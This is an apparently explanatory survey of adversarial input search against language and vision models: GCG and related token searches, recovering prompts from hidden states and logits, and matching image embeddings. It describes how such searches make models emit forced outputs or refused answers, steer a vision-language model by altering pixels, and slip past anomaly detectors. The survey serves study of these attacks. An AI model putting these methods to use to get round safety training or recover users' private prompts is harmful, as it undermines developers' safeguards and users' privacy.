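|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| stone (start) | (0.9, 1.5) | 1.08 | 1.7 |
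| cloud | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.41 | 10.1 |
| river | (0.5, 2.0) | 1.50 | 0.225 |

Rounding picks the nearest token, "apple", whose loss is higher than the loss at the start. The token with the lowest loss, "river", is the farthest away. Distance is a poor predictor of loss here because the loss is 100 times as steep in one direction as in the other.

Some methods instead search over mixtures of tokens. They give each token in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and feed the model the weighted average of the embeddings. This keeps the input among the real embeddings, but rounding to a single token can still fail. For example, "apple" has a loss of 2.5 and "cloud" has a loss of 10.1, but a mixture of two-thirds "apple" and one-third "cloud" has a loss of 0.011. The best mixture puts most of its weight on "apple", so choosing the token with the largest weight again gives a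 loss of 2.5.

*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) describes two methods that try to limit this damage. GBDA adjusts mixture weights while drawing random samples from them. At the end it draws 100 candidate texts and keeps the one with the lowest loss. PEZ rounds the soft input to the nearest real tokens at every step and computes the gradient there, but applies it to the soft input, so that small moves add up until a different token becomes the nearest. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences that round pixels in much the same way. In the example, a plain version of PEZ with a step size of 0.01 moves the soft input for seven steps before the nearest token changes from "stone" to "river".

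Someone with the weights can also skip the rounding and feed the soft input directly to the model. This shows that the network can produce the output, but not that any text makes it do so.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

The alternative is to ask what the loss would be if one real token replaced another. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, which now holds token a with embedding e_a. For a nearby vector e, the first-order approximation is

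L(e) ≈ L(e_a) + g · (e − e_a)

Substituting the embedding of another token b gives the estimated change in loss:

ΔL ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived an equivalent form of this estimate. They wrote each character or word as a list with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimate is the derivative for b's entry minus the derivative for a's. By the chain rule, those derivatives are g · e_b and g · e_a.

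One forward and one backward pass give the gradient g for every position, and the remaining work is multiplication. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that without the gradient, the search would need a forward pass for every possible swap. With 20 positions and 100,000 tokens, choosing a single swap would take about two million passes.

The estimate can be badly wrong, because a swap is a jump and the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings. At "stone" the gradient is (8, 0.2), which gives these results:

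| Swap | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| stone → apple | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| stone → river | −3.1 | −1.475 |
| stone → cloud | −11.2 | +8.4 |

The estimate correctly ranks "river" above "apple", but it ranks "cloud" highest. Moving left from "stone" lowers the loss at first, but "cloud" lies far beyond the point where the loss starts to rise again.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a news classifier that read text character by character, using the estimate to find the swaps that would raise its loss most. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township changed the label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and kept the ten most promising sequences of edits at each stage. For more than 90% of the stories, this search produced a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9.

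The edits misled people much less than the classifier, lowering their median accuracy in labelling the stories only from 87.5% to 85.7%. This may be because misspelling a word often moves the classifier's internal representation of it a long way. After "past" was changed to "pas!t", for example, the words closest to it in that representation were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task".

Whole words are harder to swap without changing the meaning for a human reader. If a search turns "a good movie" into "a bad movie", the classifier ought to change its answer, so the result is not an adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with the same part of speech and very similar embeddings, and they left common function words alone. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.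 This low rate reflects the limits on swaps as much as the search method. When the text only has to produce a chosen output and need not keep its meaning, these rules are unnecessary and the search has far more words to choose from.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, treats the estimate as a way to draw up a shortlist and lets the model decide. With the original settings, as Ben-Tov and Sharif give them, a search for a text that makes a model write "purple bicycles sing" goes like this:

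1. Start with 20 random tokens.
2. Compute the token-forcing loss and its gradient at every position.
3. For each position, use the estimate to list the 256 most promising replacements.
4. Build 512 candidate texts, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's list.
5. Run the model on all 512, keep the one with the lowest true loss, and return to step 2.

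The lists hold 5,120 swaps, so each round tests about a tenth of them. A full run of 500 rounds takes 500 backward passes and about 256,000 forward passes. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version took about an hour on one graphics processor for a language model with 12 billion parameters. In the four-token example, step 5 would measure 10.1 for "cloud" and 0.225 for "river", so the bad estimate would do no harm.

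The search also has to check that its tokens stay the same when they are written out as text and tokenized again. If it finds the tokens "hel" and "lo", a tokenizer that has a single token for "hello" will use that one instead, and the model will receive a different input with a different loss. GCG filters out candidates that change when retokenized. Changing one token at a time can also leave the search stuck where only two simultaneous changes would help, and some later methods change several tokens per round.

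Searches like GCG can also make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. GCG is best known for this use, and much of the research on text search, including Ben-Tov and Sharif's main benchmark, is about it.

### How much the gradient helps

Ben-Tov and Sharif built TROPT, an open-source framework, because existing search methods were in separate programs and researchers had tested them under different conditions. They ran 14 methods on four language models, gave each method about as much compute as one original GCG run, and ranked the methods by the lowest token-forcing loss they reached.

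HotFlip came last by a clear margin. This version always takes the swap with the best estimate and never measures the true loss, so its result supports the extra work in step 5 of GCG. GBDA and PEZ also did poorly. PAL, a variant of GCG that tests 128 candidates per round, did best, with an average rank of about 3, compared with about 4.5 for GCG.

RAL, the most surprising entry, is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, so it tests random swaps and keeps the best. Its average rank was about 5, too close to that of GCG, the standard white-box search, for the benchmark to separate them. On images, by contrast, gradients save an attacker thousands of queries. The gradient still seems to help on text, since PAL ranked clearly above RAL, though RAL also tests fewer candidates per round. As in the example, the difference between RAL and GCG is likely small because every swap is a long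 jump, so the gradient only roughly predicts its effect, and most of the progress comes from testing the swaps.

TROPT also lists what access each search method requires:

| Search method | Access |
|---|---|
| HotFlip, GCG, PAL | submit tokens, compute gradients |
| GBDA, PEZ | submit embeddings, compute gradients |
| BEAST, which builds a text from the model's own likely next tokens | submit tokens, read all next-token scores |
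| RAL | submit tokens |
| Random search, which mutates blocks of the text | submit text |

The loss also determines what access a search needs. Token forcing needs the model's scores for every token of the target, but the remote language models that TROPT supports return only text, so even random search can't use the token-forcing loss on them. A remote embedding model returns its whole output vector, so random search can use a loss such as cosine distance without access to the weights.

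Ben-Tov and Sharif used GCG to search for prompts whose embeddings resembled a given image's, then gave the prompts to an image generator. With five tokens, the search returned "tiny cup floating cat dragon", at a cosine similarity of 0.508. With 20 tokens, the similarity rose to 0.627, but the prompt began "tiny slee : float portfolio nicolas interrupted hellmert". The longer prompt was less readable because the loss depends only on the match. For a second image, the similarity fell slightly, from 0.596 to 0.589, when the length increased from 10 to 15 tokens. A longer prompt should be able to match at least as well, so the search probably didn't find the best one.

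### Searches designed by an agent

Tests of the agent-designed algorithms in *Claudini* give a cleaner measure of how well text search works. The search had to find 15 input tokens that would make the model output a target sequence of ten random tokens. The table shows losses on targets the agent had not seen, with equal computing power for every method. "Tuned" means an automatic procedure adjusted the method's settings over 100 trials.

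| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 11.21 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 11.01 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.47 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned (best earlier method) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| Agent's version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 1.85 |
| Agent's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |

These figures are evidently averages per target token. A model that gave 150,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.9 per target token, or 119 summed over all ten. An average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% per target token, and 1.85 to about 16%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, version 82 reached about 76%.

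The agent's two methods have the best averages, but tuned GCG beat both on Llama-2-7B, where it reached 3.05, even though the agent had developed its methods partly on that model.

The results also qualify TROPT's low ranking of relaxed searches. ADC searches over mixtures of tokens, but it gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token as the model predicts more of the target tokens correctly, so little rounding is needed at the end. ADC nearly matches GCG on average, and the agent's two best methods build on it.

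None of these losses is close to the lowest possible on all five models. A fifteen-token input has room for the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them, and a model that follows the instruction will produce the target. One agent, running GPT-5.5, noticed this and put the target into the starting input, which gave a loss of 0.04 on unseen targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers left that version out of their main comparison because it improved the starting point, not the search. It still shows that a good input existed where GCG, starting from random tokens, stopped at 7.62. A person would think of asking the model to repeat the target, but no single token swap turns random tokens into that request.

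### Images that steer a model's text

Many language models now accept images, so the search can again work on a continuous input. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* (January 2026) works through an example with PaliGemma 2, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The picture shows a red traffic light, the question is "should I stop or go?", and the model answers "stop". The attacker has the weights and may change the pixels but not the question.

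The loss is the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go", and projected gradient descent lowers it by adjusting the pixels:

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.125 | 11.812 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 9.062 | 13.250 | −4.19 |
| 12 | 6.969 | 13.562 | −6.59 |
| 20 | 5.562 | 13.688 | −8.13 |

By step 8 the model scores "go" above "stop". About four-fifths of the improvement between steps 4 and 20 comes from lowering "stop", and the rest from raising "go". Because this loss compares only two tokens, it could also fall while a third overtook both. Using the logit margin instead would prevent that. With "eject" as the target, the same method made the model answer "eject", which a developer who expects only "stop" or "go" may not have planned for.

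Rounding causes no trouble here because the model never looks the image up in a vocabulary. An image encoder called SigLIP turns the pixels into vectors, a projection maps them into the space of the language model's token embeddings, and the model processes them together with the embeddings of the question. These image vectors act as soft inputs, but anyone can supply them by submitting a picture. The gradient runs back from the logits through the language model and the encoder to each pixel. Saving the picture rounds each brightness to one of 256 levels, which changes it by at most about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

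An attacker who controls only part of what the model sees, such as a sticker on a road sign or a banner advertisement in a screenshot, can optimise just those pixels. NVIDIA tried this with a white square, but the resulting patches had to sit in exactly the right place, so they would be unlikely to work as real stickers. Randomly shifting, rotating and brightening the image during the search, as in Expectation over Transformation, makes such patches more robust.

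## Recovering a prompt from a language model's output

Someone who has a language model's weights and one of its outputs may want to find the prompt that produced it. An auditor might have a harmful answer and want the question that led to it. An eavesdropper might have intercepted vectors sent between two computers and want the text they were computed from. Both can run the search until the loss is almost zero, but the input they find may not be the original prompt. That depends on whether they searched over soft inputs or real tokens, and on how much of the output they could see.

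### Matching a single prediction

ModernBERT-large is a language model that predicts missing words. It completes "The animal that says bark is a ___" with "dog", and the same sentence with "neigh" in place of "bark" with "horse". In an informal experiment, someone took the model's probabilities for the "neigh" sentence as the target, started from the "bark" sentence, and used the Adam optimizer to adjust its embeddings to lower the cross-entropy. The sentences differ in one word, so recovering the prompt would mean turning "bark" into "neigh".

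The probabilities soon matched the target almost perfectly. But after 500 steps the vector that began as "bark" had moved only 0.8, while "neigh" was about 2.5 from its starting point. Its nearest token was still "bark", even after 10,000 steps. It had moved more towards "neigh" than towards any other token, but the cosine between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3. It had therefore covered about a tenth of the distance in that direction and ended roughly 2.4 away. Small changes at the other positions produced the rest of the change in the probabilities.

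The search also converged when it started from random points in the region that the vocabulary's embeddings occupy. Again the vectors moved little, and each one's nearest token stayed the same. The experimenter then tried Llama-3.2-1B, which predicts the next token, starting from 64 random sequences of various lengths and using the model's prediction for a "neigh" sentence as the target. The average KL divergence fell below 0.01 in under 1,000 steps. The small movements changed which tokens were nearest, but the new tokens were nonsense.

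The experimenter conjectures that a sentence's embeddings have far more degrees of freedom than the target constrains, that the search meets almost no local minima, and that the inputs with zero loss form a vast connected set passing close to every starting point. Only a tiny part of that set would be meaningful to a person. The first part of the conjecture is plausible, since one prediction depends on a single hidden state while the search can adjust a whole vector at every position. The results also fit the claim that a solution lies near every starting point. They don't test whether the solutions are connected, and an easy target like "horse" can't show that local minima are rare in general. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a summed absolute error of up to 0.14, so the outputs were very similar but not necessarily identical.

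### Matching the hidden states of GPT-2

A single prediction may contain too little information to identify a prompt. Benjamin Badger's *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings* describes older experiments that used a much larger target. The smallest version of GPT-2 passes its input through 12 transformer blocks in sequence, and each block returns a hidden state, a list of 768 numbers, for every position in the text. Badger recorded the first block's hidden states for a sentence and searched for an input that reproduced them.

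One version of the search gave every position an adjustable number for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Multiplying these numbers by the embedding table produced a soft input, and gradient descent reduced the L1 distance between its hidden states and the recorded ones. The search continued until this distance was smaller than the distance for a slightly shifted copy of the original input that still decoded to the same words. Badger then took the token with the largest number at each position.

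When the prompt was "This is a prompt sentence", the search returned "precarious NeighNASA Someonetre". Using the L2 distance instead of the L1 distance did not help. When Badger limited the search to 18 words, including the right ones, it returned "This some by small is".

A second version adjusted the embeddings directly and converted them to tokens at the end. Badger tried it on "The sky is blue." with trained and untrained copies of GPT-2. The larger vocabulary in the table contains only the tokens in "The sky is blue or red depending on the time of day."

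| Model | Allowed tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, one block | only those of the original | exact after 2,000 steps |
| Trained, one block | the larger vocabulary | "day or day blue or" after 20,000 steps |
| Untrained, one block | the larger vocabulary | exact after 200 steps |
| Either, all 12 blocks | the larger vocabulary | not recovered |

When the search could use only tokens from the original sentence, Badger could recover the sentence through up to four trained blocks by tuning the step size, but rarely through all 12. He suspects that trained blocks add noise to the input the search finds, so the largest number at a position is no longer a good guide to the original token.

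Cosine similarity worked no better as a goal. After 500 steps it had reached 0.96 on one trained block, but the input found decoded to "[] become Holiday trollingMa calls". Cosine matching failed even on single untrained blocks, where the L1 distance had worked, and adding a cosine term to the L1 loss gave worse results than L1 alone. Badger therefore considers it the weaker measure. Cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths, and a value of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, at which two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of that length. That isn't very close, so the nonsense at 0.96 is poor evidence about what a near-perfect match would decode to.

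The soft input produced the close match, and rounding it to tokens can undo that match, as with "apple" in the four-token example. These results therefore don't show that "precarious NeighNASA Someonetre" has the same hidden states as the original sentence. In the first version, the model also compresses 50,257 numbers per position into 768, so many different sets of numbers give exactly the same embedding, and the token with the largest number may have contributed little to the match.

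### Why different prompts have different hidden states

Allowing only real tokens changes the problem, as a model with one weight w shows. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + w·x₂, where the "tokens" are the whole numbers from 0 to 20. Two different inputs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) give the same output only if w = (x₁ − y₁)/(y₂ − x₂). There are finitely many such fractions, so if w is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of it equaling any of them is zero.

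If w = √2, which is irrational, the input (3, 14) gives about 22.799, and no other pair of tokens gives exactly the same output. If fractional inputs are allowed, every point on a line gives that output, including approximately (10, 9.05). The function is therefore one-to-one on tokens but not on soft inputs. Even among tokens, (20, 2) gives about 22.828, so someone who accepts any output within 0.1 can't tell it apart from (3, 14).

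In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right. They prove that the map from a prompt to the final hidden state at its last position, from which the model predicts the next token, is injective, meaning that different prompts give different states. This holds with probability one over the random initial weights, for all prompts within the context length, both before training and after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

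The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights:

1. The model's operations are all real-analytic, which means that near any point they equal a convergent power series. The squared distance is therefore real-analytic too.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
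3. It can't be zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts. An attention head that copies the first differing token to the last position will do.
4. Random initial weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. There are finitely many prompts, so this holds for all pairs at once.
5. A gradient step can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, apart from exceptional weights that themselves have no volume. Training therefore doesn't create collisions.

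The first step applies to the smooth activation function in GPT-2 but not to ReLU, which has a kink at zero. People can also build collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Even if two prompts have probability zero of producing the same hidden state, their states could be very close, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured distances between the last states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about five billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every possible token to each, and compared over 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which builds on the theorem, reports no exact collisions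 in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models on large sets of prompts, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

These tests cover only a tiny share of possible prompts, and computers don't store exact real numbers. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² prompts. If a computer stores each of the last state's 768 numbers in 16 bits, it can represent at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ states, so some long prompts must share one. With 32-bit numbers, there are more possible states than prompts. The guarantee therefore holds in exact arithmetic, and the measurements suggest that accidental collisions between ordinary prompts are very unlikely.

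### Reading a prompt back token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, finds the only prompt that fits by using the hidden states at every position. In a decoder-only model, the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. It uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to try first. A 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

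On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random, SIPIT recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. PEZ, which repeatedly rounds a soft input, recovered nothing in 6,133 seconds. SIPIT also recovered all 50 test prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. Badger's earlier position-by-position search failed, but it rounded only at the end and never checked real tokens along the way.

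Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study cases between those two extremes. For each position, they run Adam on one soft input until its hidden state matches the target by mean squared error. They then test the nearest tokens in order of distance and keep the first one that reproduces the state, or the nearest if none does. Their targets were the last-layer hidden states of ten-token English prompts in GPT-2 small.

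| Search | Steps per token | Tokens it may test | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 73% | 17.8 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | stops at a match | up to the whole vocabulary | 100% | 0.65 |

All three rows use the same 100 prompts. In larger or separate samples, the baseline recovered 66.9% and the high-accuracy search 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute that rise to testing more tokens, but the high-accuracy search also took twice as many steps. They report about 84% with 2,000 steps and the smaller list, so the extra steps probably account for around half of the gain. The longer list covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which means the soft input often only roughly locates the token.

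Some soft inputs matched the target closely and still led to the wrong token. Of 542 errors in the baseline runs, 417 were tokens that begin a new word, and the most common were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". The embeddings of such common tokens lie close together, so a small error in the soft input can leave it closer to the wrong token. The embeddings of names, digits and technical terms lie further apart, and the search rarely missed them. An eavesdropper can usually guess a missing "the", so these errors hide little private information.

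The searcher can also check whether the recovery succeeded without seeing the original prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski fed each chosen token back into the model and added up the errors along the prompt. The sum stayed near 10⁻¹¹ for correct recoveries, while a wrong token raised it immediately and caused errors at every later position. By the end of the prompt, the sums for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. The test works because the hidden states correspond to only one prompt, whereas a low loss for a soft input would not distinguish the original from countless others.

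Both methods need the states at all positions. The theorem concerns only the last one, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave the design of an efficient recovery from that state alone to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, shows how hard this can be. He froze several language models and trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the text from the last state. The figures are percentages of tokens that the decoder got right on web text:

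| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

In a control experiment with small transformers and 512-token inputs, the decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a model trained to store its input, 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% from an untrained model. The decoder could therefore recover tokens from the last state when it was easy to read, but training for prediction hardly made it easier to read.

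Badger concludes that these states contain little information about the input. This seems to contradict the theorem, but he distinguishes three meanings of "invertible". Transformers are not invertible over all possible vectors, but they practically always are over a finite set of texts, because every text has its own output. The third meaning requires that someone can find the inverse with limited computing power, which he sets at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. The percentages measure only how much a decoder could extract within that limit, which may be far less than the state contains.

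### From hidden states to visible probabilities

Most people never see a model's hidden states, but a complete list of next-token probabilities is nearly as good. The model multiplies the last hidden state h by a matrix W to get the logits. If wᵢ is the row of W for token i, the softmax probabilities satisfy

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Each pair of probabilities gives one linear equation for h. In GPT-2 small, 768 independent equations are enough to find h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves the general version and uses it to compress model outputs without loss.

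Together with the injectivity theorem, this means that a complete list of exact probabilities almost surely belongs to only one prompt. The Llama search described above targeted such a list. The "neigh" sentence should be the only real prompt that produces it exactly, but the search found soft inputs that came close to it from 64 random starting points.

Skapars, Manino and colleagues try to find that one prompt from the logits in *GPT, But Backwards* (ICML 2025 workshop), using an algorithm called SODA. Like GBDA, SODA searches over mixtures of tokens, but it changes Adam in three ways. It shrinks the numbers behind the mixture weights towards zero at every step, which keeps the search from settling too early. It resets Adam's running averages to zero every 50 steps. It also omits Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero, so the first step after each reset is 1.4 times the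 usual size, and later steps would grow to about three times the usual size if the gradient stayed the same. If the search hasn't succeeded after 1,500 steps, it restarts from random values.

After every step, SODA takes the token with the largest weight at each position and runs the model on the resulting text. It stops only if this text reproduces the target output, even if the soft input already does.

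The main test was to recover 10,000 random inputs of one to ten tokens to TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, from all the logits for one output token. SODA recovered 79.5% of the inputs exactly. The earlier method PIA recovered 19.7%, PEZ 14.1% and GCG 11.8%. Plain gradient descent on embeddings recovered 24.6%, and searching over mixtures without SODA's three changes (shrinking, resets and dropping the correction) was no better, at 23.4%. Removing only the shrinking lowered SODA's rate from 79.5% to 20.0%. Removing only the resets lowered it by about 35 percentage points, as did restoring only the correction.

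Success depended heavily on the length of the prompt:

| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2, 85 million parameters | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
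| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

Prompts were about equally hard to recover from the two GPT-2 models, although one is almost 18 times larger. They were harder to recover from both Qwen models, which Skapars and colleagues attribute to Qwen's larger vocabulary. The comparison can't separate the effect of vocabulary from other differences between the model families. The larger Qwen model was also clearly harder than the smaller one at five and seven tokens. Every model had the same number of search steps, so searches on larger models took more computing power.

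Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. With the same settings, SODA recovered 95.7% of excerpts from children's stories and 87.6% of Reddit comments. Adding a term that favours fluent text raised recovery of the story excerpts to 98.1% but lowered recovery of random inputs from 79.5% to 75.3%. With 100 different starts, SODA found some natural prompts of up to 17 tokens.

When SODA had all the logits, every text it reported as a match was the original prompt. Its failures on ten-token prompts are therefore not evidence that two prompts can share an output, because in those cases it found no match. When the search assumed the wrong length for prompts of one to five tokens, it never found a text with the same logits.

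### What is lost when only text is visible

A chat window shows text, and some programming interfaces add the scores of a few leading tokens. Skapars and colleagues measured how much this matters with random prompts of up to three tokens on TinyStories-33M, and 1,000 search steps for each. The table gives the share they recovered exactly:

| Visible at each output position | 1 output token | 10 | 25 | 100 |
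|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| The highest logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| The five highest | 19.5% | 66.7% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| The 100 highest | 91.8% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

Using 100 logits, 0.2% of the total, worked nearly as well as using all of them. Adding more output tokens helped most when each one revealed little. In the bottom row, the extra tokens made the search slightly less successful, presumably because one position already determined the prompt and the others only complicated the loss.

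With text alone, many matches were also wrong. When only one output token was visible, 98.2% of the texts that met the search's condition were not the original prompt. The share fell to 48.8% with ten output tokens and 15.0% with 25. The first figure is so high because about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ three-token prompts lead to only 50,257 possible next tokens, so on average about 2.5 billion prompts share each one.

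With 50 or 100 visible tokens, Skapars and colleagues found no wrong matches, but the search recovered fewer than 17% of the prompts. The output may therefore identify the prompt but give the search little guidance. Their loss for text measures how far each visible token is from being the model's first choice. A token that is already the first choice adds nothing to the loss, even if the other probabilities differ greatly from those under the original prompt. These tests also assume that the model always writes its most probable token. Most deployed systems choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts.

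SODA did much worse on longer prompts, even with logits. It fully recovered none of 5,000 invented messages that contained personal details and were 15 to 24 tokens long. It did put 139 tokens of personal information in the right place, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers, but these were less than 1% of those it could have found.

Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, argue against judging a search by whether it returns the original prompt, because many prompts can lead to the same text and the test would count other working prompts as failures. They treat the task as synthesis and look for any prompt that makes a model write a chosen text. Their method, DLMI, also searches over mixtures of tokens, but it adds random noise at each step so the model receives something closer to a sample of single tokens. It learns how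 sharp that sample should be separately for each position.

The target texts are 20 tokens long and have adjustable difficulty. The easiest consist of the model's most probable token at each step, and the hardest use tokens ranked around 21st. In the printed examples with ten-token prompts, SmolLM3-3B reproduced 24 of the 25 targets completely, but the much smaller SmolLM2-135M reproduced only two. The prompts look nothing like instructions to repeat the text, and fewer than 20% of their tokens overlap with the target. For SmolLM3-3B, the prompts' perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, lies between 1.7 million and 31 million. By comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 tokens would give any text a perplexity of 100,000.

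Denamganaï and Subr's measure suits synthesis, but it doesn't help establish what a user typed. This matters in a case Skapars and colleagues describe, where someone publishes a harmful text and falsely claims that a company's model wrote it. If the company searches using only the text and finds a nonsensical prompt that produces it, that is weak evidence for the accusation, since such prompts seem to exist for almost any short text. A match on the full logits would be much stronger evidence.

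A failed search is harder to interpret. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, and Skapars and colleagues infer that a failure gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. But the confidence also depends on how likely such a prompt was before the search. If the company thought the chance was 50%, a failed search lowers it to about 9%. If other evidence had already put the chance at 90%, a failed search lowers it only to about 47%.

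## Matching the internal representation of another image

In most of the experiments below, the target output is the embedding of a second picture, and the goal is to reproduce that embedding while barely changing the first picture.

Suppose picture A shows a cat, picture B shows a racing car, and a network f turns any picture into an embedding of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The searcher computes f(B) once, then starts from x = A and lowers the loss ½‖f(x) − f(B)‖² by gradient descent, clipping every pixel to within the perturbation budget of its value in A. The loss uses B's embedding but not its pixels directly, so nothing in it makes x look like a racing car.

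### The first experiments

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) introduced this search in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They let each colour value change by at most 10 of its 255 levels and used box-constrained L-BFGS, the same optimiser as Szegedy and colleagues. Their main network was CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, and they mainly targeted its last hidden layer, whose output is a vector of 4,096 numbers.

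The loss contained no class labels, but matching the target picture's internal representation usually changed the predicted label to the target's as well. In 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet never gave the altered picture the label of the picture it was made from, and in 95 it gave the label of the target picture. The other networks tested gave the target's label in 97% to 100% of cases. People could see no trace of the target picture in the altered one.

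The embeddings did not match exactly, so Sabour and colleagues judged how close they were by comparison with natural pictures. In 71% of the pairs on CaffeNet, the altered picture and the target picture had the same three nearest neighbours in embedding space. On GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the figure was 87%. Only 8% of the altered pictures were closer in embedding space to their starting picture than two pictures of the starting class typically are to each other.

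They also checked whether the altered embeddings were unusual in other ways, such as lying to one side of the natural embeddings around the target. By two measures, the altered embeddings looked typical of that neighbourhood, so a detector that searches for strange embeddings would have little basis for flagging them. Tramèr and colleagues later used the same idea, with logits as the target, to evade a detector that relied on adversarial examples producing abnormal scores.

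The search came closer to its target at layers near the output than at layers near the input, where it had to be allowed larger changes to the picture. When the experimenters reconstructed pictures from each layer's activations for an altered picture, the reconstructions from early layers still resembled the starting picture, while those from late layers resembled the target.

These pictures transferred poorly to other networks, which mislabelled 54% of them on average but usually didn't give them the target's label. An attacker without the weights of the network under attack can thus often disturb an image's embedding, but can't easily make it match a chosen target.

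### Vision transformers

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) ran the search on the image encoder of Meta's ImageBind, a model that places pictures, text and sounds in one embedding space. The encoder has 630 million parameters and turns 150,528 colour values into 1,024 numbers.

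They minimized the squared-error loss above by plain gradient descent, with no perturbation budget. The average pixel change grew during the search but stayed very small. A run took about 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.09 and about 25,000 at 0.001. Pictures of cats ended up with the embeddings of a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra, and ImageBind classified them accordingly. The same procedure worked on several other vision transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin, and on pictures from three datasets.

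Such small changes were enough partly because of their direction. The embedding changed about 100 times as fast along the directions the search took as along random ones. This is the difference between an optimised perturbation and random noise, measured here on a vector.

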